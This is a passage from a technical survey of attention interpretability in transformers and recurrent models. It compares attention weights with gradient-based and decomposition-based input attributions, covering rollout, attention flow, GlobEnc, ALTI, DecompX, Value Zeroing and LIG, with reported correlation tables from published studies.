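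$$r_{\alpha c\cdot z}=\frac{r_{\alpha c}-r_{\alpha z}r_{cz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{\alpha z}^2)(1-r_{cz}^2)}} .$$

If $r_{\alpha c}=0.5$ and both scores have a correlation of 0.7 with closeness, their partial correlation is only 0.02. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses partial correlations to compare image attributions. It reports similar trends with the Pearson and Spearman versions, but slightly more stable results with Pearson when scores nearly tie. For text, a researcher would also want to control for special tokens and punctuation, which attract attention regardless of their position.

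Shuffling destroys these regularities, so agreement can easily exceed a shuffled baseline. A stricter baseline compares one head's attention with the input contribution of another head in the same layer, at the same position in the same sentence. If the correlation is just as high after the swap, the agreement reflects what the heads have in common. In the three-token example with eleven mixing layers, all heads have practically the same input contribution, so swapping changes almost nothing. Distances need such a baseline even more than correlations do, because they have no fixed value for unrelated lists. Two flat lists are close whatever produced them, while two lists that each concentrate on one random token almost always have a total variation of 1.

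### Agreement does not establish faithfulness

Several researchers have treated agreement between attribution methods as evidence that the methods are faithful. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested this practice on five language datasets in *Order in the Court*. They compared five established attribution methods with one another and with an attention-based explanation, using 500 test examples per dataset. They applied every method to the predictions of two models, DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads text in both directions.

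The average Kendall correlation between the established methods was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Apart from pairs that approximate the same calculation, hardly any methods agreed on DistilBERT. If agreement were a test of faithfulness, at most one of them could be close to the truth, and we could not tell which from the correlations. Neely and colleagues reject this test, arguing that a ranking of words captures only a narrow part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For instance, when two sentences contradict each other, neither of the two words that clash is obviously more important.

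High agreement can mislead too. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP had a correlation of 0.94 for the BiLSTM on film reviews, but Grad-SHAP is based on Integrated Gradients, so the two are likely to share its errors. Neely and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating with rank correlation only where the correct ranking is known. Jukić and colleagues think agreement adds credibility when combined with other tests, but concede that this assumes most of the methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify.

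Researchers can still reasonably use a correlation to check whether attention weights and input contributions match. When the two differ, a correlation can't show which describes the model better.

### Recurrent models with and without mixing

Jain and Wallace made an early version of this comparison in 2019. They computed gradients with respect to the input words, whereas their models' attention weights applied to the encoder's hidden vectors. They scored each word by the absolute value of the dot product between its embedding and the gradient of the prediction, with the attention weights held fixed. For each text, they then computed the Kendall correlation between these scores and the attention weights.

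Jain and Wallace tested the BiLSTM and what they called an averaging encoder, which passes each word separately through a linear layer and then sets negative values to zero. The table gives mean correlations. Where they list results for several classes, it uses the first.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film-review sentences | 19 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
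| IMDB, full film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups, sports posts | 115 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Anemia, hospital summaries | 2,188 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| CNN, question answering | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2, question answering | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 14 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

On every dataset, attention matched gradients better when the encoder didn't mix information between tokens. Both encoders read the same texts, so length doesn't explain the difference. Length does affect how many individual correlations are significant, as Jain and Wallace note. The mean correlations for SST and IMDB were almost the same, but 59% of the SST correlations were significant, while all of the IMDB ones were. The Kendall correlation between two random rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.17 for 19 tokens and 0.05 for 179, so a much weaker correlation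 can be significant in a long review.

The averaging encoder didn't reach a correlation of 1, and the scoring method explains why. If $W$ is the linear layer, $S_t$ selects the entries that the encoder leaves positive at word $t$, and $\theta$ contains the weights of the output layer, the gradient score of word $t$ is proportional to

$$\alpha_t\,\lvert\theta^\top S_tWe_t\rvert .$$

This is the attention weight times how strongly the word's own content pushes the prediction. So mixing does not cause the shortfall from 1 to 0.69 on SST. The further drop to 0.40 comes with the recurrent encoder.

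Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words can add noise to a Kendall correlation, so they repeated the comparison with leave-one-out scores, which measure how removing a word changes the prediction. The averaging encoder's attention also correlated with these scores more strongly than the BiLSTM's did, by about 0.375 on average. Noise among irrelevant words should have lowered all these correlations, but gradients and leave-one-out scores still agreed with each other better than either agreed with the BiLSTM's attention, except on SNLI.

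Changing the encoder affects more than mixing, however. The two networks learn different functions, and the averaging encoder was markedly less accurate on the question-answering tasks. Neely and colleagues' own BiLSTM, which used the same design, was 82.3% accurate on film-review sentences with every attention weight fixed at the same value and 82.6% accurate with learned attention. For full reviews, the figures were 87.4% and 87.2%. If the weights hardly affect accuracy, training puts little pressure on them to align with the important words.

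Attention weights can also be a poor guide to what matters at the attention layer itself. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights in trained text classifiers and recorded how the predictions changed. Gradient-based rankings of the weights often predicted these changes better than the weights' sizes did. Mixing in the encoder can't explain this, because the experiment changes the weights on the vectors that the attention layer sums.

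### Two correlations for every head in BERT

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Pascual and colleagues made the comparison inside a transformer. They ran uncased BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 1,800 examples from the development set of MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The examples ranged from 6 to 64 tokens, with a median of 34, and totaled 63,456 tokens. Across the model's 144 attention heads, that makes about 9.1 million attention distributions.

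The 64-token limit, which kept the attention weights identifiable, means that the results cover only short inputs.

Pascual and colleagues correlated the attention distribution for every head and position with two sets of contributions to the same head output, then averaged over positions to get one value per head.

| | Previous-layer contribution | Input contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 90% of heads above 0.85, all but two above 0.7 | most heads below 0.5 after four layers, median below 0.25 in the last four |
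| Spearman | 75% of heads above 0.95, only four below 0.9 | median below 0.7 by layer 3, below 0.25 in the last layer |

Attention thus describes most heads well in terms of the vectors they receive, but it becomes a poor guide to the input words as depth increases. In the first column, the Spearman values tend to be higher than the Pearson values, so heads evidently preserve the order of the weights better than their sizes. In the single-head example with "river", "bank" and "flooded", the gradient shares likewise rank the words exactly as attention does, but the softmax path lowers their Pearson correlation with the weights to 0.96. Pascual and colleagues treat the high correlations as validation of Hidden Token Attribution, reasoning that attention weights precisely represent the flow of information within a head. The correlations are also consistent with a weak softmax path in most BERT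 heads.

The decline in the second column shows that BERT's hidden vectors draw more on some tokens than on others, because mixing alone doesn't have to lower a correlation. Brunner and colleagues found that after layer 1, 30.6% of the median hidden vector's gradient share comes from its own token. If a head in layer 2 put all its weight on a position with that share, and the other 69.4% came evenly from all the other tokens, both correlations would still be exactly 1, even though the total variation would be 0.69. Because even mixing can leave the correlations unchanged, they probably understate how much of the distribution has moved in the early layers.

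The median correlation is low at the top of BERT, even though a token is still the largest contributor to its own hidden vector there about 70% of the time. These results are compatible because a token that contributes moderately to many hidden vectors can have the largest total, as A did in the three-token example. Brunner and colleagues measured the 70% figure on a different set of sentence pairs, but the results would be compatible even if the pairs were the same.

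Pascual and colleagues don't adjust the correlations for position. Since nearby tokens contribute most throughout BERT, part of the remaining agreement in the later layers could arise because both measures give nearby tokens high scores. Adjusting for position might therefore lower the correlations further, particularly for heads that attend locally.

### From past to future tokens

Pascual and colleagues also examined the direction in which heads attend. For each head, they added up the attention given to every relative position, such as two tokens back or three ahead. They then divided each total by how often a token occurred at that position, so that distant positions would not score low merely because short sentences lack them.

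In the early layers, most heads drew more on past tokens than on future ones, and three heads in layer 2 gave future tokens almost no weight. In later layers, most heads attended mainly to future positions. The German and Arabic versions of BERT showed the same trend on 1,800 examples each. Pascual and colleagues suggest that BERT processes language from left to right, as people do, despite its bidirectional training.

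This reversal is much weaker in input contributions, which are spread far more evenly over past and future tokens after layer 4. Pascual and colleagues explain that hidden vectors at future positions already contain past context by the time later heads attend to them.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a head attends only to the position two tokens ahead, so the average position of its attention is +2. If the vector there takes half its content from its own token and a quarter from each of the two tokens before it, the average position of the input contribution is

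$$0.5\times2+0.25\times1+0.25\times0=1.25 .$$

In the scalar mixing model, the average position of the words contributing to a head's output equals the average position the head attends to plus the average shift within the vectors it reads. If early layers move content from earlier words to later positions, a late head's attention to later positions partly cancels that shift. The attention maps accurately show that late heads read from later positions, but they don't show that these heads depend mainly on later words.

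### What becomes of the five attention patterns

Kovaleva and colleagues had sorted BERT's attention maps into five types. Vertical maps have the stripes already described. In diagonal maps, each position attends to itself or a near neighbour. A third type combines vertical and diagonal patterns. In block maps, attention stays within a text segment, and heterogeneous maps have no simple shape. Pascual and colleagues found all five types in BERT and compared examples of each with the corresponding input contributions.

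The vertical stripes faded, as expected if the separator stores general context. Diagonal and combined patterns also lost their shape and came to resemble the heterogeneous ones, although tokens near the diagonal still tended to contribute most.

The mixing matrix predicts how much a diagonal pattern should fade. If a head at position $j$ attends only to that position, its input contribution is row $j$ of the matrix. Brunner and colleagues found a median own-token share of 14.4% after layer 6. A perfectly diagonal head in layer 7 would therefore typically get only about 14% of its input contribution from its own token and the rest from context.

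Only the block patterns kept their shape, up to layer 4, because the early layers mix tokens mostly within a segment.

Pascual and colleagues chose these sequences at random from the dataset, but they compared the patterns by eye and did not score how far each one fades. The block result is still useful because it matches in detail what we would expect from mixing. If gradient quality declined with depth, that could also blur the vertical and diagonal patterns, but it would not obviously explain why blocks survive.

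### Is mixing the cause?

Pascual and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the mixing of context, and their design supports this. The two correlations use the same attention distribution, head output and attribution method. They differ only in whether the output is attributed to the vectors entering the head or to the model's input embeddings.

Moving the reference point to the embeddings also lengthens the gradient's path, which then runs through every normalization, feed-forward block and softmax below the head. The gradient is exact at the actual input, but with more nonlinear steps it may be a worse guide to the effect of a real change, such as replacing a word. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) suggests that explanation methods may disagree more as models become more complex. The path from the embeddings to a late BERT head is a more complex function than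 the head alone, so some of the loss of agreement with depth might have causes other than mixing.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, made a similar change of reference point in smaller models. They trained a BiLSTM and a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on three classification tasks. They then correlated attention with the importance of the words and with the importance of the hidden vectors, both measured for the model's prediction. These are their mean Kendall correlations with ordinary softmax attention:

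| Model and dataset | Words, gradient | Hidden vectors, gradient | Words, leave-one-out | Hidden vectors, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| BiLSTM, 20 News | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, 20 News | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

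Attention agrees better with gradient scores for the hidden vectors in all six cases, which fits the mixing explanation. The improvement is large for the BiLSTM but modest for the transformer, as one might expect with only two layers. With leave-one-out scores, the transformer shows no improvement, and on two datasets agreement is lower for hidden vectors. Meister and colleagues describe the leave-one-out correlation as stronger for hidden vectors across all models, but their table doesn't show this for the transformer.

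One possible reason is similarity between the hidden vectors. If someone removes vector $h_i$ from a weighted average $o$ and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, the average changes by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}(o-h_i).$$

When $h_i$ is close to the average, removing it has little effect even if its weight is large. Leave-one-out scores therefore depend on both a vector's weight and how distinct it is, so they may not follow attention even when the reference point stays the same.

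Meister and colleagues also measured how evenly the influence on each hidden vector was spread over the words, on a scale from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. On IMDb the average was 0.71 for the BiLSTM and 0.76 for the transformer. Yet measuring gradients at the hidden vectors instead of the words raised the gradient correlation by 0.41 for the BiLSTM and only 0.09 for the transformer. So the amount of mixing alone doesn't determine the gap in correlation. It also matters which tokens mix into which vectors, as the example of even dilution suggests.

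Other researchers tried to reduce mixing through training. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks in a BiLSTM, to keep their hidden vectors from all pointing in similar directions. According to Neely and colleagues, this raised the correlation between attention and Integrated Gradients. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that a word-level training objective made attention in recurrent models a more credible explanation.

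Jukić and colleagues tested two training penalties on DistilBERT. One pushed hidden vectors apart, and the other, called tying, kept each hidden vector close to its own word's embedding. On film-review sentences, the average Pearson correlation among four attribution methods was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.27 with the first and 0.60 with tying. Tying also raised agreement on the other three datasets. So keeping vectors close to their own words seems to matter more for agreement than making them differ from one another.

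None of those four methods uses attention weights, however, so this result bears only indirectly on the gap. Agreement also varied within a single trained model. On the same sentences, it was 0.24 for examples the model classified correctly throughout training and 0.36 for those it sometimes got wrong. Mixing may therefore not be the only cause of disagreement. Jukić and colleagues suggest that small changes hardly affect the output for easy examples, so gradient-based methods have little to measure.

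A direct test would measure the mixing and check whether it predicts the input contribution. For a head in layer $l$, the procedure is to calculate the Hidden Token Attribution scores of every hidden vector after layer $l-1$, arrange them as the rows of a measured mixing matrix $\hat M$, and multiply the head's attention distribution by it. The share of the gap that mixing explains is then

$$1-\frac{D(\alpha\hat M,\,c)}{D(\alpha,\,c)} .$$

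A value of 1 means that measured mixing explains the entire difference, and a value of 0 means that it explains none of it. Pascual and colleagues did not do this multiplication, so their results show how far attention and input contribution diverge but not how much of the divergence mixing explains.

Even a perfect gradient would not always give a value of 1. In the earlier example where the vector at A was ten times as sensitive as the others, the actual input contribution after one layer was (0.44, 0.15, 0.41), while $\alpha\hat M$ is (0.28, 0.17, 0.55). The total variation from the actual contribution falls from 0.49 for attention to 0.16 for the prediction, so mixing explains about two thirds of the gap. Normalizing only the final result, rather than each row of $\hat M$, would close the rest of the gap in this example. In a real model, any remaining difference would come from the directions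 of the vectors, cancellation between paths, or the head's own softmax path. Freezing the head's attention weights would isolate the effect of the softmax path.

The test also needs a baseline, because in deep layers the rows of $\hat M$ may be so similar that any set of weights gives nearly the right answer. The result would be convincing only if a head's own attention weights predicted its input contribution better than those of another head in the same layer. The calculation takes a lot of compute but is feasible on a sample. A hidden vector in BERT-base has 768 entries, so the complete Jacobians for one layer of a 34-token sentence take about 26,000 backward passes.

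This test could show that attention and mixing combine as the chain rule predicts, but not that gradients measure dependence correctly. $\hat M$ and $c$ contain the same derivatives through the lower layers, so any distortion there would affect both. To check for such distortion, a researcher would have to replace words in the input, measure how much each hidden vector and the head's output change, and repeat the comparison with those measurements in place of gradients.

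## Methods that trace attention back to the input tokens

To find which input words a head depends on, one has to combine its attention weights with the mixing in the layers below. Hidden Token Attribution can measure that mixing, but it takes thousands of backward passes per sentence, so researchers have looked for estimates that need less computation. Most of their methods build a table of token-to-token contributions for each layer and multiply the tables together. Multiplying a head's row of attention weights by the result estimates how much each input token contributes to that head. Most papers test a complete model instead of single heads. They estimate how much each word contributes to the final hidden vector of the classification token, which a classifier uses to make its prediction.

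### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema used only the attention weights. They average the weights over all heads in a layer to get a matrix $W$, add the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and halve the sum so that each row still adds up to one:

$$A^l=0.5\,W^l+0.5\,I,\qquad \tilde A^{\,l}=A^l A^{l-1}\cdots A^1 .$$

The product $\tilde A^{\,l}$ is the rollout. Its entry for position $j$ and token $i$ is the sum, over all routes between them, of the product of the weights along each route.

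Attention flow starts from the same adjusted weights but treats them as capacities, like the widths of pipes. For each token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds how much could pass between the hidden vector and that token without exceeding any capacity. A single route can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows, and routes that share a connection must also share its capacity. The scores don't sum to one, because each token's score is calculated separately. Flow is also much slower than rollout. With $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema report that flow takes on the order of $d^2n^4$ steps, compared with $dn^2$ for rollout.

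The earlier three-token example shows how the two differ. Its head gives tokens A, B and C weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and the matrix $P$ describes the mixing in each layer below. With one mixing layer, position C can pass on at most 0.25 to token A, and the other two positions can pass on 0.05 each, so the flow to A is 0.35. This table rescales the flow scores to sum to one:

| Mixing layers | Method | A | B | C |
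|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rollout | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.550 |
| 1 | Flow | 0.269 | 0.192 | 0.538 |
| 2 | Rollout | 0.403 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Flow | 0.366 | 0.244 | 0.390 |

After two layers, flow still ranks C first, although A contributes more in the scalar model. Rollout is exact here because the example satisfies its assumptions.

Real models don't satisfy these conditions. Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, so only $0.5^{12}\approx0.0002$ of a token's content passes through 12 layers without going through an attention head. With the average preserved share of 81% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, the figure would be 0.08. Rollout therefore mixes tokens too quickly. It also treats all heads as equally important and leaves out value vectors, signs and feed-forward blocks. In decoder-only models, causal masking adds a bias towards the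 first tokens.

### Tests on verb agreement

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small encoder with six layers of eight heads. It read a sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural, with an accuracy of 96%. For 2,000 sentences, they compared the classification token's row in each layer with two measures of how much each word mattered to the prediction. One was the gradient with respect to the word. The other, called blank-out, was the change in the probability of the correct answer when they replaced the word with a marker for an unknown word. These are the mean Spearman correlations:

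| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| | Flow | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| | Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The averages hide a lot of variation, with standard deviations between 0.22 and 0.49 across sentences.

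Layer 6 gives the fairest comparison because the classifier uses the vector it produces. Raw attention in layer 3 affects the prediction only through three more layers, which also use the other positions, so its low correlation is weak evidence against raw attention. At layer 6, tracing attention back to the input improves the correlation with gradients only moderately, but improves the correlation with blank-out scores a great deal.

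Raw attention in the first layer scores 0.69 against blank-out, nearly as high as the 0.71 for rollout through all six layers. The vectors entering layer 1 have not yet mixed, so its weights refer directly to words. On this task, tracing mostly recovered a ranking that was already visible in the first layer's weights.

The drop in layer 1 from 0.53 to 0.22 comes entirely from the classification token moving to the top of the ranking. In that layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity matrix. This halves every weight in the classification token's row and then adds 0.5 to the token's weight on itself, leaving the order of all the other tokens unchanged.

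Results on a pre-trained model were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with gradients on 100 examples, using a DistilBERT model that classifies film-review sentences. In the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, and no method exceeded 0.14 in any layer they reported. Rollout's assumptions seem to have worked better for the small agreement model than for DistilBERT.

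### Replacing attention weights with measured contributions

GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues, measures the residual connection's share of each layer's output, which rollout fixes at half. It splits the output into one vector per input position, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done for the attention block, and also passes these vectors through the layer's second normalization. It takes the length of each vector as that position's contribution. The vector carried by the residual connection counts towards the position's own contribution, so GlobEnc multiplies the layers' contribution tables without adding an identity matrix. GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward block's direct effect, but the block's output still affects the standard deviation that the second normalization divides by.

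Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on film-review sentences (SST-2), sentence pairs (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They added components one at a time, multiplied the tables over all layers and correlated the result with gradient-times-input scores for the correct class:

| Contributions in each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
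| Attention weights, residual fixed at half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Weighted value vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Weighted value vectors, residual fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Weighted value vectors and residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

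Giving the residual connection a realistic share makes a large difference whether a method uses attention weights or value vectors. Multiplying the tables across layers also matters. On SST-2, GlobEnc's last-layer table alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the gradient scores, while the product of all the tables had a correlation of 0.77. The product had already reached 0.74 by layer 6, so the later layers changed the ranking of words very little.

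Using the length of a vector as its contribution has a drawback, however. A long vector counts as a large contribution even if it points away from the layer's output, and a few entries with unusually large values can dominate its length. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore proposed ALTI, which measures how close each vector comes to the output instead. If $y_j$ is the attention block's output at position $j$ and $T_{ji}$ is the part that comes from position $i$, the contribution is

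$$c_{ji}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_j\rVert_1-\lVert y_j-T_{ji}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_j\rVert_1-\lVert y_j-T_{jk}\rVert_1\big)} .$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds the absolute values of the entries, so extreme entries have less influence than they would if the entries were squared. ALTI then multiplies the tables of all layers together, as rollout does.

For example, suppose three positions contribute $(3,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ to an output of $(4,1)$. Their Euclidean lengths give shares of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21, while ALTI gives 0.80, 0.20 and 0. The third vector's share is 0 because it is as far from the output as the zero vector, although the output would have been $(5,0)$ without it. ALTI can also give a score of zero to a contribution larger than the output. If two positions contribute $(8,2)$ and $(-4,-1)$, the output is again $(4,1)$, but both scores are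 zero and the formula is undefined. This requires strong cancellation, which may be rare in practice because the residual vector makes up most of the output.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting words. Their main score, comprehensiveness, is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class after removing up to half of the tokens, starting with those that a method ranks highest. A larger fall suggests that the method found words the model relied on. The results for BERT were:

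| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Gradient norm | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.284 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI also did best on sufficiency, which measures how well the highest-ranked words alone preserve the prediction. Rollout did worst on both scores for all three datasets. To see what the new measure contributed, Ferrando and colleagues compared Euclidean distances with Euclidean vector lengths. On film-review sentences, comprehensiveness was 0.300 with distances and 0.134 with lengths. Adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference, though it had been essential when Modarressi and colleagues used lengths. This may be because distances are less affected by the outlier entries that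 the two normalizations scale in opposite directions.

Across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, ALTI's scores agreed better than gradient scores did. This suggests that ALTI is stable, but a stable method can still be wrong. ALTI stops at the final hidden vector and leaves out the classifier, so it gives the same explanation for every class.

### Keeping vectors instead of numbers

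GlobEnc and ALTI both reduce each contribution to a non-negative number before multiplying across layers, so contributions that arrive by different routes can't cancel. DecompX, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets them cancel by carrying the contributions as vectors through all the layers and measuring them only at the end.

The calculation is easiest to follow without normalization and feed-forward blocks. Let $x_{j\leftarrow i}^{l}$ be the part of hidden vector $j$ after layer $l$ that comes from input token $i$. At the bottom of the model, each position contains only its own embedding. Each layer then updates the parts with the attention weights it has already computed:

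$$x_{j\leftarrow i}^{l}=x_{j\leftarrow i}^{l-1}+\sum_h\sum_k\alpha_{jk}^hW_{OV}^h\,x_{k\leftarrow i}^{l-1}.$$

The parts always add up to the actual hidden vector. In the earlier example where token A's two routes to a head nearly cancel, carried vectors give the same small total as the gradient.

If the attention weights are frozen, each carried vector is the Jacobian from token $i$ to hidden vector $j$, multiplied by the token's embedding. Carrying vectors therefore gives the same result as gradient times input through a frozen network, without any backward passes. This removes the part of the disagreement between attention weights and gradients that comes from signs, directions and residual shares. It doesn't include a token's effect on where later heads attend, because the attention weights stay fixed.

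Feed-forward blocks need an additional rule for dividing a nonlinear output among its inputs. One option is integrated gradients, which Kobayashi and colleagues used. Different rules can give an input different shares, even though the shares under each rule add up to the same hidden vector.

### Removing one value vector at a time

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, avoids choosing such a rule by running the layer again. To measure how much position $j$ uses position $i$, it sets the value vector at $i$ to zero in every head, leaves all attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at $j$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

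$$C_{ji}=1-\cos\big(e_j^{\,l,\neg i},\,e_j^{\,l}\big).$$

The new output passes through both normalizations and the feed-forward block, so the score includes their actual effects. Removing the entire token would also change the keys and queries, and therefore the attention pattern the method is supposed to analyse. However, Value Zeroing misses any influence a token has through the attention weights, such as that of the zero-value separator in the earlier example.

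Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection intact, so its scores don't show how much of its old vector a position keeps, and multiplying them across layers requires an assumption about that share. Cosine distance also exaggerates differences between tokens, because for small angles it grows with the square of the angle. If removing one token turns the output by 10 degrees and removing another turns it by 5, the first gets about four times the score. Normalized Value Zeroing scores will therefore usually be more concentrated than shares based on gradients or vector lengths.

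The paper tested the method on sentences in which one known word determines the correct form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" determines "do". Knowing the relevant word provides a standard that doesn't depend on gradients. The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical tests, and the paper used half of the 4,276 examples for evaluation. BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases without fine-tuning and 99% with it, so it must have used the relevant word. Raw attention gave that word less weight than random scores would. Value Zeroing gave it the most weight of the methods for measuring context mixing.

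Gradients highlighted the relevant word only in the early layers, and the paper took this as a sign that gradients are unreliable for analysing single layers. To check this, it trained small classifiers to read singular or plural from the masked position's hidden vector after each layer. Before fine-tuning, their success correlated at 0.65 with Value Zeroing's scores for the relevant word and at −0.96 with gradient-times-input scores. But context mixing would produce this negative correlation even if the gradients were perfectly accurate. Once a layer has copied the plural from "pictures" into the masked position, the prediction depends less on the vector at "pictures", and the classifier at the masked position does better. The gradients in this test measure how much the prediction still depends on each position's vector, while Value Zeroing measures what the current layer moves between positions.

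The paper also multiplied the tables across layers and compared the totals with blank-out scores:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weighted value vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, but at 0.31 it still leaves most of the ranking unexplained. Some of the shortfall may come from blank-out itself, since replacing an irrelevant word can change the prediction in small, unsystematic ways.

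### Tracing a prediction

All these methods ask what a hidden vector contains. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, ask which parts of the input support a particular prediction. Their method combines attention gradients with relevance propagation, which starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and distributes it backwards through the network. At each step, a unit $i$ divides its relevance $R_i$ among its inputs $x_j$ in proportion to their positive contributions:

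$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{(x_jw_{ji})^+}{\sum_{k}(x_kw_{ki})^+}\,R_i,$$

where the superscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Residual connections are a problem for this approach because the rule for them allows negative contributions. If the two branches contribute 100 and −99 to a sum of 1, they receive relevances of 100 and −99, and such values can grow quickly over many layers. Chefer and colleagues solve this by rescaling each branch according to the size of its total relevance. The branches in this example then receive 0.503 and 0.497, which keeps the values stable but gives positive relevance to the branch that reduced the output.

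For each head, the method multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It keeps the positive products, averages them over the heads and adds the identity matrix:

$$\bar A=I+\frac1H\sum_h\big(\nabla A_h\odot R_h\big)^+ .$$

The product of these matrices over all layers gives each token's score. A head that attends strongly to "river" adds little if the prediction doesn't depend on that weight. The scores are therefore more useful for explaining a decision but unsuitable for estimating the head's input contribution, which exists whether or not later layers use it. Because negative products are removed, evidence against a class can't cancel evidence for it.

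Most of Chefer and colleagues' tests used an image transformer. They masked the most relevant pixels first and calculated the area under the accuracy curve, where a lower value is better. This area was 17.0% for their method and 20.1% for rollout. When they used the scores to separate objects from the background, their method classified 79.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.5% for rollout. Using only the layer nearest the output still gave 78.3%, so most of the improvement came from gradients and relevance within that layer rather than from tracing through earlier layers. On film reviews, their method matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than the other methods did.

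A later version of their method leaves out relevance propagation and multiplies each attention weight by its positive gradient. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) adapts this version to models that answer questions about images in free text. It gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive, and to layers with large gradients or near the output. It repeats the calculation for every generated token and combines the results. Shen reports a rank correlation with human visual attention more than 46% higher than that of earlier methods. This shows that the maps resemble where people look, which may differ from what the model uses. Shen also assumes that later layers should get more weight, and doesn't derive this from the model's computation.

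This version combines layers by adding $ER$ to a running matrix $R$. The result is $(I+E)R$, so the update is still a matrix multiplication, although Shen describes it as an additive alternative to rollout. It does not use rollout's fixed residual share, but it does repeatedly multiply attention patterns.

### Two approaches from 2026

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, apply integrated gradients inside a single layer. LIG stands for Layer-wise Integrated Gradients. For a head's output $u_j$, the method moves all the incoming vectors $z_i$ along straight lines from a baseline $z_i^0$ to their actual values. It measures the distance that the output has moved and attributes it to the inputs:

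$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}=(z_i-z_i^0)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{z_i}\big\lVert u_j(a)-u_j(0)\big\rVert\,da .$$

Here $a$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions add up to the total distance the output moved, whereas plain gradient norms don't add up to any particular quantity. The contributions also include changes in the attention weights as $a$ increases, which rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI leave out.

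Suzuki and colleagues used this to check whether a layer's contributions can be calculated in two steps, first from tokens to heads and then from heads to the layer's output. They multiplied the shares from the two steps, added the products over the heads, and compared the result with shares calculated for the layer as a whole. On 1,700 sentences with BERT-base, the smallest average Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares was 0.214, with a baseline that replaced every incoming vector with the vector at the output position. With a baseline of zero for the whole layer, the smallest was 0.769. For comparison, two lists that each assign the full share to a different token are 1.41 apart.

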